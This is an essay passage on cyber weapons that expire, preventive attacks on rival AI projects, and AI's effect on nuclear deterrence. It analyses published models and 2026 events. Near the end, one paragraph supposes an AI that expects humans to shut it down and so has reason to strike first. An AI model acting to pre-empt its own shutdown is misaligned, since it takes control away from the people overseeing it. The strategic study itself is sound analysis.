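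## Cyber weapons that expire

Cyber attacks seldom kill anyone and governments rarely admit to them, so they don't appear in counts of wars. They matter here because a cyber weapon can stop working at any time. It usually consists of knowledge of a flaw in the target's software and a working method of using that flaw, called an exploit. A flaw that the software's makers don't know about is called a "zero-day", because they have had no days to fix it.

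A cyber weapon that relies on a software flaw can stop working when the flaw is fixed. The software's makers may find the flaw themselves or hear about it from someone else, and then issue a patch. Using the flaw can also reveal it, because the victim can study the attack and warn others. A programmer may even remove the faulty code by chance in a routine update, disabling an exploit that nobody else knew about. An exposed missile, by contrast, is lost only if an enemy attacks it.

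### When to use an exploit

Using an exploit today on something minor may make it unavailable for a war, but an exploit saved for a war may stop working before then. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) describes this choice with two probabilities. Persistence is the chance that an unused exploit will still work next year, and stealth is the chance that a used one will. The stakes, meaning what the owner would gain from using the exploit now, vary from year to year. The owner knows this year's stakes but only the odds for later years, so the best policy is to use the exploit whenever the stakes reach a set threshold.

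The value of an exploit under such a policy is

V = (chance × gain) ÷ [(1 − *wP*) + chance × *w*(*P* − *S*)],

where *P* is persistence, *S* is stealth, "chance" is the probability that a year's stakes reach the threshold, and "gain" is the average stakes in the years when they do. The factor *w* is 0.9, because a gain next year counts for a little less than one today.

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, persistence is 0.8, stealth is 0.4 and the yearly discount factor is 0.9. With a threshold of 3, the owner uses the exploit in four years out of six and gains an average of 4.5 per use. The exploit is then worth 3 ÷ 0.52 = 5.77, more than with any other threshold. Using it lowers its chance of surviving the year from 0.8 to 0.4, which reduces its expected future value by 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1. Using it is therefore worthwhile only when the stakes are at least 3.

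The same formula gives the other rows below, each of which changes one number in the first.

| Persistence | Stealth | Lowest stakes worth acting on | Value of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 4 | 6.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 5.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 9.46 |

The more persistent an exploit is, the more reason its owner has to wait, because it will probably still work when something important happens. Greater stealth favours using it now, because it will probably still work afterwards. An owner whose exploit has low persistence faces use-it-or-lose-it pressure and should act even when little is at stake.

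Rare but very large stakes make it worth waiting longer. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner in the first row should wait for at least 8 and act in only half of all years. The stakes in international politics look more like these than like the rolls of an ordinary die. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders not to judge their safety by quiet years, since an attacker may be saving its best exploits for a crisis.

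### Fitting the model to real attacks

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to three cyber campaigns and one economic dispute. The first was Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Early use made sense under the model because Stuxnet's persistence was probably low, its stealth was good and the stakes were high. The worm relied on four zero-days. If each had a 90 per cent chance of lasting a year, independently of the others, the chance of all four lasting the year was about 66 per cent. Its designers took great care to hide it, and it went undetected for 17 months. Delaying Iran was worth most before Iran could build a bomb.

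Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco soon afterwards was not very stealthy. It spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Mistakes in the program suggested haste. Axelrod and Iliev presume that Iranian leaders were in a hurry to show that they were not passive, which made the stakes high enough to justify using the weapon immediately.

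China's everyday cyber espionage was harder to explain because the stakes were only moderate. China may have expected its exploits to expire soon, or expected careless victims not to notice, and some did not notice for years. The fourth case was China's halt to rare-earth exports during a 2010 dispute with Japan. Japan released a detained Chinese fishing captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources. The model implies that China should have saved the threat of a halt for something bigger, because the threat could have lasted for years if unused and was bound to weaken once used.

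These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. Axelrod and Iliev estimated persistence and stealth after the events, and when China's behaviour in 2010 did not fit the model, they concluded that China had made a mistake. The model also has only one attacker, and they acknowledge that a case in which two sides hold exploits against each other would need a fuller analysis.

### How long flaws used to last

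The best older measurements come from a RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. According to Federal Times, it covered more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, about 40 per cent of them still unknown to the public. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that the flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than about 18 months and a quarter more than nine and a half years. Outsiders had found only about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a given stockpile after a year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. An exploit seller told Motherboard that the average life was closer to one year.

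That disagreement changes the model's result. If the risk of discovery is constant, a flaw with an average life of 6.9 years has about an 87 per cent chance of lasting another year, compared with about 37 per cent for a flaw with an average life of one year. If using an exploit halves its chance of survival, the owner should wait until the stakes reach 3 in the first case, but use it whatever the stakes in the second.

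RAND's figures are also weak evidence of what rival states know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the data set is small and may be unusual, and that it shows only how often flaws became public, so it misses cases where another intelligence agency found the same flaw and kept it secret.

The United States has a procedure for deciding whether to keep a software flaw for its own use or tell the software's maker. A low rate of rediscovery favors keeping it, because a patch does little for the public if nobody else knows about the flaw. In Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016), the researcher Jason Healey disputed the common belief that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the American government, held hundreds or thousands of unknown flaws. Even a small stock loses value once others can use AI to find the same flaws.

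### AI on both sides

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to Transformer's *The Pentagon is already suffering the consequences of banning Anthropic*. The company withheld the model from the public and gave about 40 organisations access through Project Glasswing. The CyberWire cited a report that the NSA was also using the model. The newsletter *Last Week in AI Security* (2026) reported that the project had found more than 10,000 critical flaws by late May.

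When defenders find flaws this quickly, everyone's exploits become less persistent. In the table, a fall in persistence from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 3 to 1. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that the growing market in zero-days would have this effect, because more searching leads to more rediscovery and so to earlier use. But AI can also help defenders notice intrusions, which weakens the pressure to use exploits early. If stealth then drops from 0.4 to 0.1, the threshold rises from 1 to 2, and the exploit is worth only about 3.9.

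Attackers can use the same models to replace the exploits they lose. If the owner in the first row could replace a lost exploit half the time, the threshold would fall from 3 to 2. That owner would attack more often but worry less about any particular exploit. The pressure to attack is strongest for a state with a limited stock of exploits and poor AI whose rival is about to search all of its own software, because many of the state's exploits could stop working at once.

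Publishing a patch also starts a race between attackers and operators, because the patch reveals where the flaw was. In RAND's older data, the median time to build a working exploit was 22 days. In May 2026, attackers were using a flaw in Drupal, a system for running websites, within 48 hours of its patch. This is only one case, but it shows how little time operators may have. An older study cited by Axelrod and Iliev found that about 30 per cent of published flaws were still unpatched after a month.

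### The PHP fixes of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by roughly 70 per cent of websites. On 20 October its maintainers warned of two critical flaws and released emergency fixes the next day. OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026). But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the fixes. Both accounts can be true if news of the flaws spread while the maintainers were still preparing the fixes.

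*PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Wiz, who helped disclose the bug, described it as a decade old and said AI had made it much easier to turn into a working exploit. After surviving for about ten years, the flaw lost most of its secrecy within days. Anyone who had been saving it would have known from the public warning that many targets were about to disappear.

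AI had sped up the search for flaws more than the work of removing them. Patching began quickly but took longer to finish. InfoQ describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and whether it had taken effect. The Dutch cyber security agency took its own website offline as a precaution. Several security companies had already seen attempts to exploit the flaws before the fixes came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). On 19 November the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

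### Weaknesses in the cryptography itself

Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets computers check who they are communicating with. A weakness in the mathematics of one method affects every system that uses it, so no single company can fix it with an update. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not say which methods were affected or whether they had found the same weaknesses. But if two laboratories can make such discoveries within months of each other, a rival state may be able to make them too.

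Replacement standards designed to resist future quantum computers already exist, and according to the companies they do not share the newly found weaknesses. But adopting them takes time. According to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026), an order of June 2026 gave American government agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems establish secret keys, and until the end of 2031 to change digital signatures. After the new findings, Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own deadline forward to the first half of 2027.

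Even a completed switch to post-quantum encryption cannot protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. The NSA warned, in an advisory quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, that adversaries were collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The weapon does not expire against those records, although the secrets in them become less useful with age. Reading them requires no new intrusion, so stealth is nearly perfect unless the reader acts too openly on what it learns. The model implies that a state able to read such records should do so at once, without waiting for a crisis.

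The warning gave defenders a head start, but rivals also learned from it that there was something to find and roughly how long it would be useful. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes officials trying to warn the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. Nobody has publicly shown that any state already has a working attack, but one that does now has more reason to use it before its targets change their systems.

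The next dispute was over who should control the research. On 6 December, Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). The agency was also considering security clearances for such work and a "first look" at significant findings. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed reports of such a request.

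A pause could keep details from rivals, but it would not stop them from doing their own research. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, says it would be unwise and unworkable to tell the laboratories to stop, and asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. Only people with access to classified information can say whether it did, but if so, the laboratories shortened the life of an American secret by reporting them. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, emphasises a less contested remedy, which is to build systems that can switch encryption methods easily. This would also shorten the life of the next such weapon.

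### Why this is not like a nuclear first strike

A state that loses an exploit loses an opportunity, but not its means of deterring an attack, as it might if it lost its exposed missiles. In Ellsberg's terms, losing an exploit barely changes how bad it would be to be struck first. The prospect of losing one therefore gives a government little reason to start a war, though it may be a good reason to spy or commit sabotage before the exploit expires.

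Cyber attacks also seldom disarm the victim. Iran appears to have repaired the damage at Natanz within two months, and Aramco's most important systems were on separate networks that the attack did not reach. An attacker who wanted to disable a whole country's forces would need many exploits to work on the same day, without being able to test them fully in advance. If a plan needed ten exploits, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of still working, the chance of all ten working would be about 11 per cent. The victim could also retaliate with non-cyber weapons. An attack on the systems that control nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous, because it could threaten the victim's ability to retaliate.

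A cyber attacker can choose one target, hide its role and try again later. Stuxnet did its damage slowly over many months, and Chinese espionage continued even though victims often discovered it. A government can therefore relieve the pressure to use a cyber weapon before it expires by carrying out small, deniable operations that fall well short of war, perhaps including sabotage of a rival's AI projects. These operations are risky because the victim cannot easily tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing something worse.

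The transition period may also have no clear end. Submarines and silos eased the fear of a first strike for years, but programmers introduce new flaws every day as they write new code. Axelrod and Iliev described the supply of undiscovered flaws as constantly renewed, after researchers had found more than 1,200 serious problems in two web browsers in three years. AI might change that if developers use it to check code before release and to fix the backlog of old flaws. The most dangerous years would then be when AI finds flaws faster than people can install the fixes, and the events of late 2026 suggest that those years have begun.

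## Would states attack a rival's AI development?

States could go beyond small, deniable sabotage of a rival's AI projects. Leaders might consider destroying a foreign data centre, even at the risk of war, if they believed it was about to give a rival lasting dominance.

The argument that states might attack starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, though definitions differ. Such systems could do AI research, so each generation might help build a better one, a process called an intelligence explosion. The result would be artificial superintelligence, far more capable than any person at nearly everything. If the first state to build it could disarm or dominate the others, the shift in power would be larger and faster than any in history, creating an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem.

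An attack on a rival's AI project before it succeeds would be preventive, though some authors call it pre-emptive. It makes sense only if the rival's advantage would be decisive, would arrive too quickly for others to keep pace, and would last. The attacker must also be able to tell how far the rival has got and have a good chance of stopping it.

### Why racing gives rivals a reason to attack

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A month later, in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examined the case for racing to build it. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but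 they argue that if both are true, Chinese and Russian leaders would see an American project as a threat to their countries' existence and would have good reason to attack it.

A state's clearest reason to attack would be to protect its nuclear deterrent. Superintelligence would be decisive only if it could take away a nuclear power's second-strike capability. Leaders who expected to lose that capability would have to choose between risking war now and permanent insecurity later. They would know that an all-out attack on the United States was suicidal, but they might hope to keep a limited one from escalating. Katzke and Futerman think that conventional weapons and cyber operations could make an attack more likely, because they seem less likely to bring full-scale retaliation.

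They see three ways in which a state could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but the case for racing assumes that they do. The state might hide the project, but that is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or the rivals might think they could win the race themselves, but then the race is close and the first state may lose. American advocates of racing have made the first two even less likely by making their case in public. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

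Anyone who thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be intolerable should expect Chinese leaders to think the same of an American lead. That belief could give a state a motive to attack, but it is harder to establish that the state would decide to do so. It could understand the danger, know about its rival's project and expect to lose the race, yet still not attack because it thought an attack would fail or end in nuclear war.

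### The beliefs that make an attack attractive

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) built a framework of the variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applied it to AGI. They consider that a state might fight either to deny a rival the advantages of AGI or to secure them for itself. The second aim would apply to a country that had AGI first and wanted to keep its monopoly, as some Americans wanted to keep theirs on the atomic bomb.

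The newsletter Import AI quotes the main finding of RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect that the changes will come rapidly and that the first country to develop and adopt AGI will keep its lead.

An example with invented numbers shows why the combination matters so much. Suppose that a rival's lasting dominance would harm a state as much as a nuclear war, and that the harm in either case is 100. An attack has an even chance of stopping the rival's project and a one-in-four chance of leading to nuclear war, so its expected harm is 25. Four leaders differ in how likely they think it is that AGI will bring sudden change, that sudden change would be militarily decisive, and that a decisive lead would last.

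| Sudden | Decisive | Lasting | Chance of lasting dominance | Loss an attack would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.5% | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 40.5% | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 72.9% | 36 |

Only the last of the four leaders would attack. Even a leader who was almost sure that AGI would be sudden and decisive would wait if the lead seemed as likely to fade as to last. The rival's ability to retaliate matters just as much. If the chance of nuclear war were 40 per cent, even the last leader would hold back. Even the most sceptical of the four would strike if the rival could do so little in return that the attacker would lose only 5. Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria were closer to that case.

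Similar beliefs have already influenced American policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after the release of ChatGPT, policy circles adopted the ideas that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The United States responded by restricting China's access to advanced chips. So officials can hold these beliefs and still choose a policy well short of an attack, at least while their own country is ahead.

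Import AI concludes from the RAND finding that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, even though informing them seems obviously right. Keeping them ignorant is also dangerous, because leaders who first grasped the issue during a crisis would have little time to check what their advisers told them.

An analysis summarised in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they are unsure how large or near the danger is. It suggests that such pressure could make the periods both before and after AGI's arrival dangerous. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes debate over whether the greatest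 risks come from the ambiguous years before AGI or from the race itself.

### How large and lasting a lead might be

A country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that this would not happen automatically. AGI would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and the conversion might sometimes fail completely. Katzke and Futerman also think that the benefits of AGI short of superintelligence might go to the state that spread it best through its economy, which may not be the state that invented it.

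Military fears centre more on superintelligence than on AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report concerns that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon, among others, doubts that it could overcome the countermeasures available to nuclear powers. But the risk of preventive attack depends more on which side worried leaders believe than on which side is right.

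Expectations of how fast AI will advance technology vary widely. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI continues to grow without an agreed slowdown. At that pace, a three-month lead, which is about how long the best Chinese models took to match the best American ones in 2026, would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress. But the follower would speed up too and reach the same point three months later, so the leader would have to do something decisive within those three months. Sceptics point out that even brilliant designs must go through procurement and production, and that factories take longer than three months to build.

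The speed of AI progress also affects whether states would attack. If AI improves gradually, rivals have little reason to attack because they have time to build their own systems and keep rough parity. A sudden improvement would give them a strong reason, but very little time to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out. The case for attacking is therefore strongest when leaders foresee a sudden improvement well in advance. They might then act without clear evidence, because they would expect it to arrive too late.

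Spies could also make any lead short-lived, according to some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues, since a trained AI model is a set of files that a thief can copy. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Theft is much less dangerous than bombing, and it gives the state that has fallen behind the technology itself, while bombing would only delay its rival. But a copy would help only if the thief had enough computers to run it and the original system had not improved greatly in the meantime.

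### What rivals could see and destroy

It is easier to know that a rival's AI project exists than to know how close it is to success. Satellites can detect large data centres, and a project that uses tens of thousands of specialised chips leaves many other traces. But the same buildings can run ordinary commercial services or train a new kind of system. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that estimates of what a system can do are often wrong. Stokes divides the arrival of AGI into four phases: both countries pursue it, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. He accepts that the phases may blur together if nobody can observe when AGI appears.

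Even fairly good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one suspicious project in twenty is about to produce superintelligence, and that analysts judge each project correctly 80 per cent of the time. Out of 100 suspicious projects, they would flag four of the five dangerous ones and 19 of the 95 harmless ones, so only about 17 per cent of their alarms would be correct. Hidden nuclear programmes raised the same problem in Debs and Monteiro's model, and AI programmes may be even harder to assess.

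Destroying a data centre is not technically difficult. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States, though not to stop the development of AGI. Stopping a large country's AI programme would be much harder. If a project had a year of work left and an attack destroyed half of its computers, the remaining half might finish the work in two years, or sooner if the country brought in computers from elsewhere. Researchers would still know what they had learned, and copies of the trained models could survive at other sites. The victim might also move what was left to hidden sites.

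A delay could still be very valuable to an attacker that was also racing to develop AI, because it might then finish first. The victim would see this too, and would have a strong reason to hit the attacker's data centres in return. Even if the attacker meant only to prevent its rival's dominance, the victim could see the attack as a bid for dominance, and the attacker might find it hard to prove otherwise.

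### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that this prospect of mutual sabotage could keep the peace. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals answer a bid for AI dominance with sabotage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each side's ability to retaliate discourages a nuclear attack.

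Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the forecast that great powers will fear for their security and survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, and will stop the rival by force. The trigger is an aggressive bid for dominance by one state. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are especially worried about a project that hands AI research over to AI systems, because it could lead to an intelligence explosion that the project's owner might not control. Other states could respond first with spying and covert cyber sabotage, then with open cyberattacks, and finally with physical attacks on data centres or their power supplies.

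Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the leading AI powers are already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because a destabilising project is relatively easy to sabotage. A government that expected its rivals to wreck such a project would not start one, so the rivals would not need to act. To make this deterrence more stable, they suggest that governments tell one another how they would respond, keep large data centres away from cities, and let rivals check that a project is not dangerous.

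Comparing MAIM to nuclear deterrence can be misleading. Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack, and it can deter even if it comes too late to save anybody. Sabotage under MAIM has to succeed before the rival's project does. That makes it a preventive attack, so MAIM would keep the peace by making all the major powers visibly ready for preventive attacks on one another.

Such a threat must be very reliable to deter. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 50 to the state that makes it, and a failed one leaves that state worse off by 10. The bid is worth making unless rivals can stop it more than about 83 per cent of the time. To do that, they must notice the project in time, be willing to act and then succeed. Even if each step has a 90 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, they will stop the bid only 73 per cent of the time. If success is worth 100, they need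 to stop it more than about 91 per cent of the time. The belief that superintelligence brings enormous power makes rivals more willing to sabotage a project, but it also makes a government more willing to gamble on finishing one.

### Thresholds, targets and escalation

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticized the proposal in a 2025 commentary. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of them, restates the main objections. The threat is not credible, because neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. There is also no obvious threshold for attacking, so neither government would know what the other would tolerate. According to the essay, the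 threat probably would not deter AI progress at all, especially if one side thought it could reach superintelligence before the other acted.

MAIM partly addresses the problem of targets because its early responses are cyber operations against a particular project, which don't require an attacker to destroy hundreds of sites. But a government that expected such sabotage would disconnect its important systems from outside networks and keep backups of its work. If covert methods failed, the attacker would have to accept failure or escalate to methods that could start a war. Getting caught during a covert operation could also start one, since the victim can't be sure what else the intruder has planned.

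The proposal suggests the automation of AI research as a threshold. This is more definite than "a bid for dominance", but companies are already crossing it gradually. Rendall and colleagues think that the crucial role of AI coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. By late 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading American companies, and no rival government had openly attacked those companies. It is hard to say when a rival should act between that stage and a fully automated laboratory. A government may be too late if it waits for certainty, but an early strike will seem like an attack on an ordinary business.

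The objections apply more to physical attacks than to minor sabotage. Rivals may well damage each other's projects occasionally without stopping either one, which would be neither war nor the stable deterrence that MAIM is meant to produce. Mueller has since turned to a different approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should focus on withstanding whatever a rival's AI makes possible, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down.

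### Sabotage as a game

Two rational players in a race can also end up sabotaging each other without provocation. In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does.

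With invented payoffs, each country might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by sabotaging whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the rival sabotages. Both therefore sabotage, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have gotten if both had cooperated.

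Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow from a breakthrough, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because two players who expect to meet again can often cooperate for fear of losing the other's cooperation later. Wonder weapons may be part of the reason cooperation breaks down, since a player who expects a breakthrough to end the contest has little reason to protect a good relationship. In the example, cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least one in three, but that threshold rises to 78 per cent if wonder weapons raise the gain from sabotaging a cooperative rival from 4 to 10.

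In the last version, competition adds to risks that both countries share, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Root finds that these shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. In the example, suppose the risks reduce each country's payoff by 2 whenever either one sabotages the other. Sabotaging a cooperative rival then brings only 2, less than the 3 from cooperating with it. Each side now prefers to cooperate if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so.

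Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to race. They believe the danger of losing control of superintelligence is one reason states should see the race this way. The two models therefore differ mostly in the payoffs they assume. Sabotage prevails if leaders care more about beating their rival than about the dangers they share with it, and restraint becomes possible if they don't. Neither model can establish which is true of the current leaders in Washington and Beijing.

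### The American debate in 2026

Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, published *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. *Superpowers and AGI* asks what the United States should do if AGI is near, without predicting that it will arrive. American models are ahead, but China might still achieve a surprise breakthrough. Stokes argues that Washington should then consider measures to stop China from getting AGI first, from diplomacy and spying to cyber operations and, at the extreme, military strikes on data centres. Those strikes could come before China had AGI.

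Press coverage, such as Wilkins's (2026) Futurism article *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, concentrated on the strikes, but Stokes formally recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes him warning that strikes would be the most dangerous choice and the most likely to end in war. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

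Such an exercise could well make an attack less likely, by showing officials how little they would know and how badly a strike might go. It could also alarm China, whose planners might find it as hard to interpret as the Soviet bomber exercises of 1969.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how China might use them. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) used the words "extremely reckless" in the headline of its article, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026). It said the idea turns an imagined technology into a reason to attack civilian infrastructure in China and would push technological competition towards a shooting war. Guancha's view is not necessarily the Chinese government's.

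Chinese scholars have tended to stress shared danger. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, argues that no country can manage the most serious risks of advanced AI alone, and that AI safety should be an important subject in high-level talks with the United States. Katzke and Futerman report that Chinese strategists value a nuclear relationship in which both countries remain vulnerable, even though their forces are unequal. On that view, an American system that could remove China's ability to retaliate would be much more threatening than one that only made America richer. China's official policy is not to use nuclear weapons first. Its recent build-up has raised doubts about that policy, which does not rule out conventional or cyber attacks.

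China may not be racing towards AGI in the way many Americans suppose. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI industry as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet appear bent on superintelligence. If the United States attacked in the belief that China was seeking superintelligence, it could destroy a programme with other aims. The attack would also give China a much stronger reason to seek it, as the Osirak raid may have given Iraq a stronger reason to seek a bomb. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told officials to set up a channel for further talks.

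### Doubts about preventive war

Rendall and colleagues take the danger of an AI race seriously but give several reasons to doubt that it would lead to preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attacker might be unable to eliminate a rival's programme, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Above all, the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war with the other over an activity that looks harmless.

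Some of these reasons will last longer than others. Policymakers will take superintelligence more seriously as AI systems improve, and Rendall and colleagues note that the expected arrival of AGI has quickly moved closer. A programme that depends on a few very large data centres may become more exposed to attack if those sites grow, or less exposed if developers learn to spread the work among many smaller ones. Nuclear retaliation is likely to remain the strongest restraint as long as leaders trust their own weapons to survive, but many of them would fear that those weapons could become vulnerable.

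Rendall and colleagues accept that a state might still take the risk of attacking, as the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. They think this is most likely if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. But Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, knew roughly what they could do and could demand that the Soviet Union remove them. A government that suspected an intelligence explosion might have only indirect evidence, and it could not easily check whether its rival had stopped.

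A race could also lead to war without anybody deciding to attack an AI programme. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues think competition over AI would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Also, if one side had secretly penetrated the other's military networks, both might enter a confrontation expecting to win. Fearon attributes the 1904 war between Russia and Japan to a similar difference in what each side knew.

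Some people would want to stop an AI project even if they did not fear the country that owned it. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban on dangerous AI development. He argued that superintelligence might kill everyone, whoever built it. A government that believed this would care little whether a rival's lead would last, and would not be reassured by the rival's promise to use the system kindly. It might be reassured by proof that the system was safe, or by a halt it could verify.

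The AI system could also become a party to the conflict. Rendall and colleagues describe a case in which people fear that an AI is about to gain the upper hand, while the AI expects them to shut it down. Like Schelling's householder and burglar, each might then have a reason to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate. Here, too, people would have to act before the system became superintelligent, so a government that feared losing control of its own project could face the same time pressure as a rival that feared the project would succeed.

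## AI, nuclear retaliation and false warning

Nuclear states made their weapons less exposed than they were in the 1950s by putting missiles in silos, or by hiding them in submarines and on trucks. AI is good at finding things in large amounts of data, so it threatens the hidden weapons more than the buried ones. If it revealed where the submarines and trucks were, some states could be roughly as exposed as the United States was in 1956. A state might also act on a mistaken fear that its hidden weapons could be found.

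### What a disarming strike would have to achieve

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six conditions that an attacker would have to meet at the same time. It would have to destroy the enemy's silos, find and sink every missile submarine, and find and destroy every mobile launcher, which Russia and China have but the United States, Britain and France do not. It would also have to prevent the enemy from launching on warning, which means firing once sensors show an attack but before any warhead has landed. Finally, it would need defences against any surviving missiles and leaders willing to break the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

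A missile defence would let the attacker miss a few missiles, as with the partial shields of the 1980s, but the other parts of a first strike interfere with one another. Sinking submarines one by one over a week would alert the silo crews, so the attacker has to do nearly everything within minutes.

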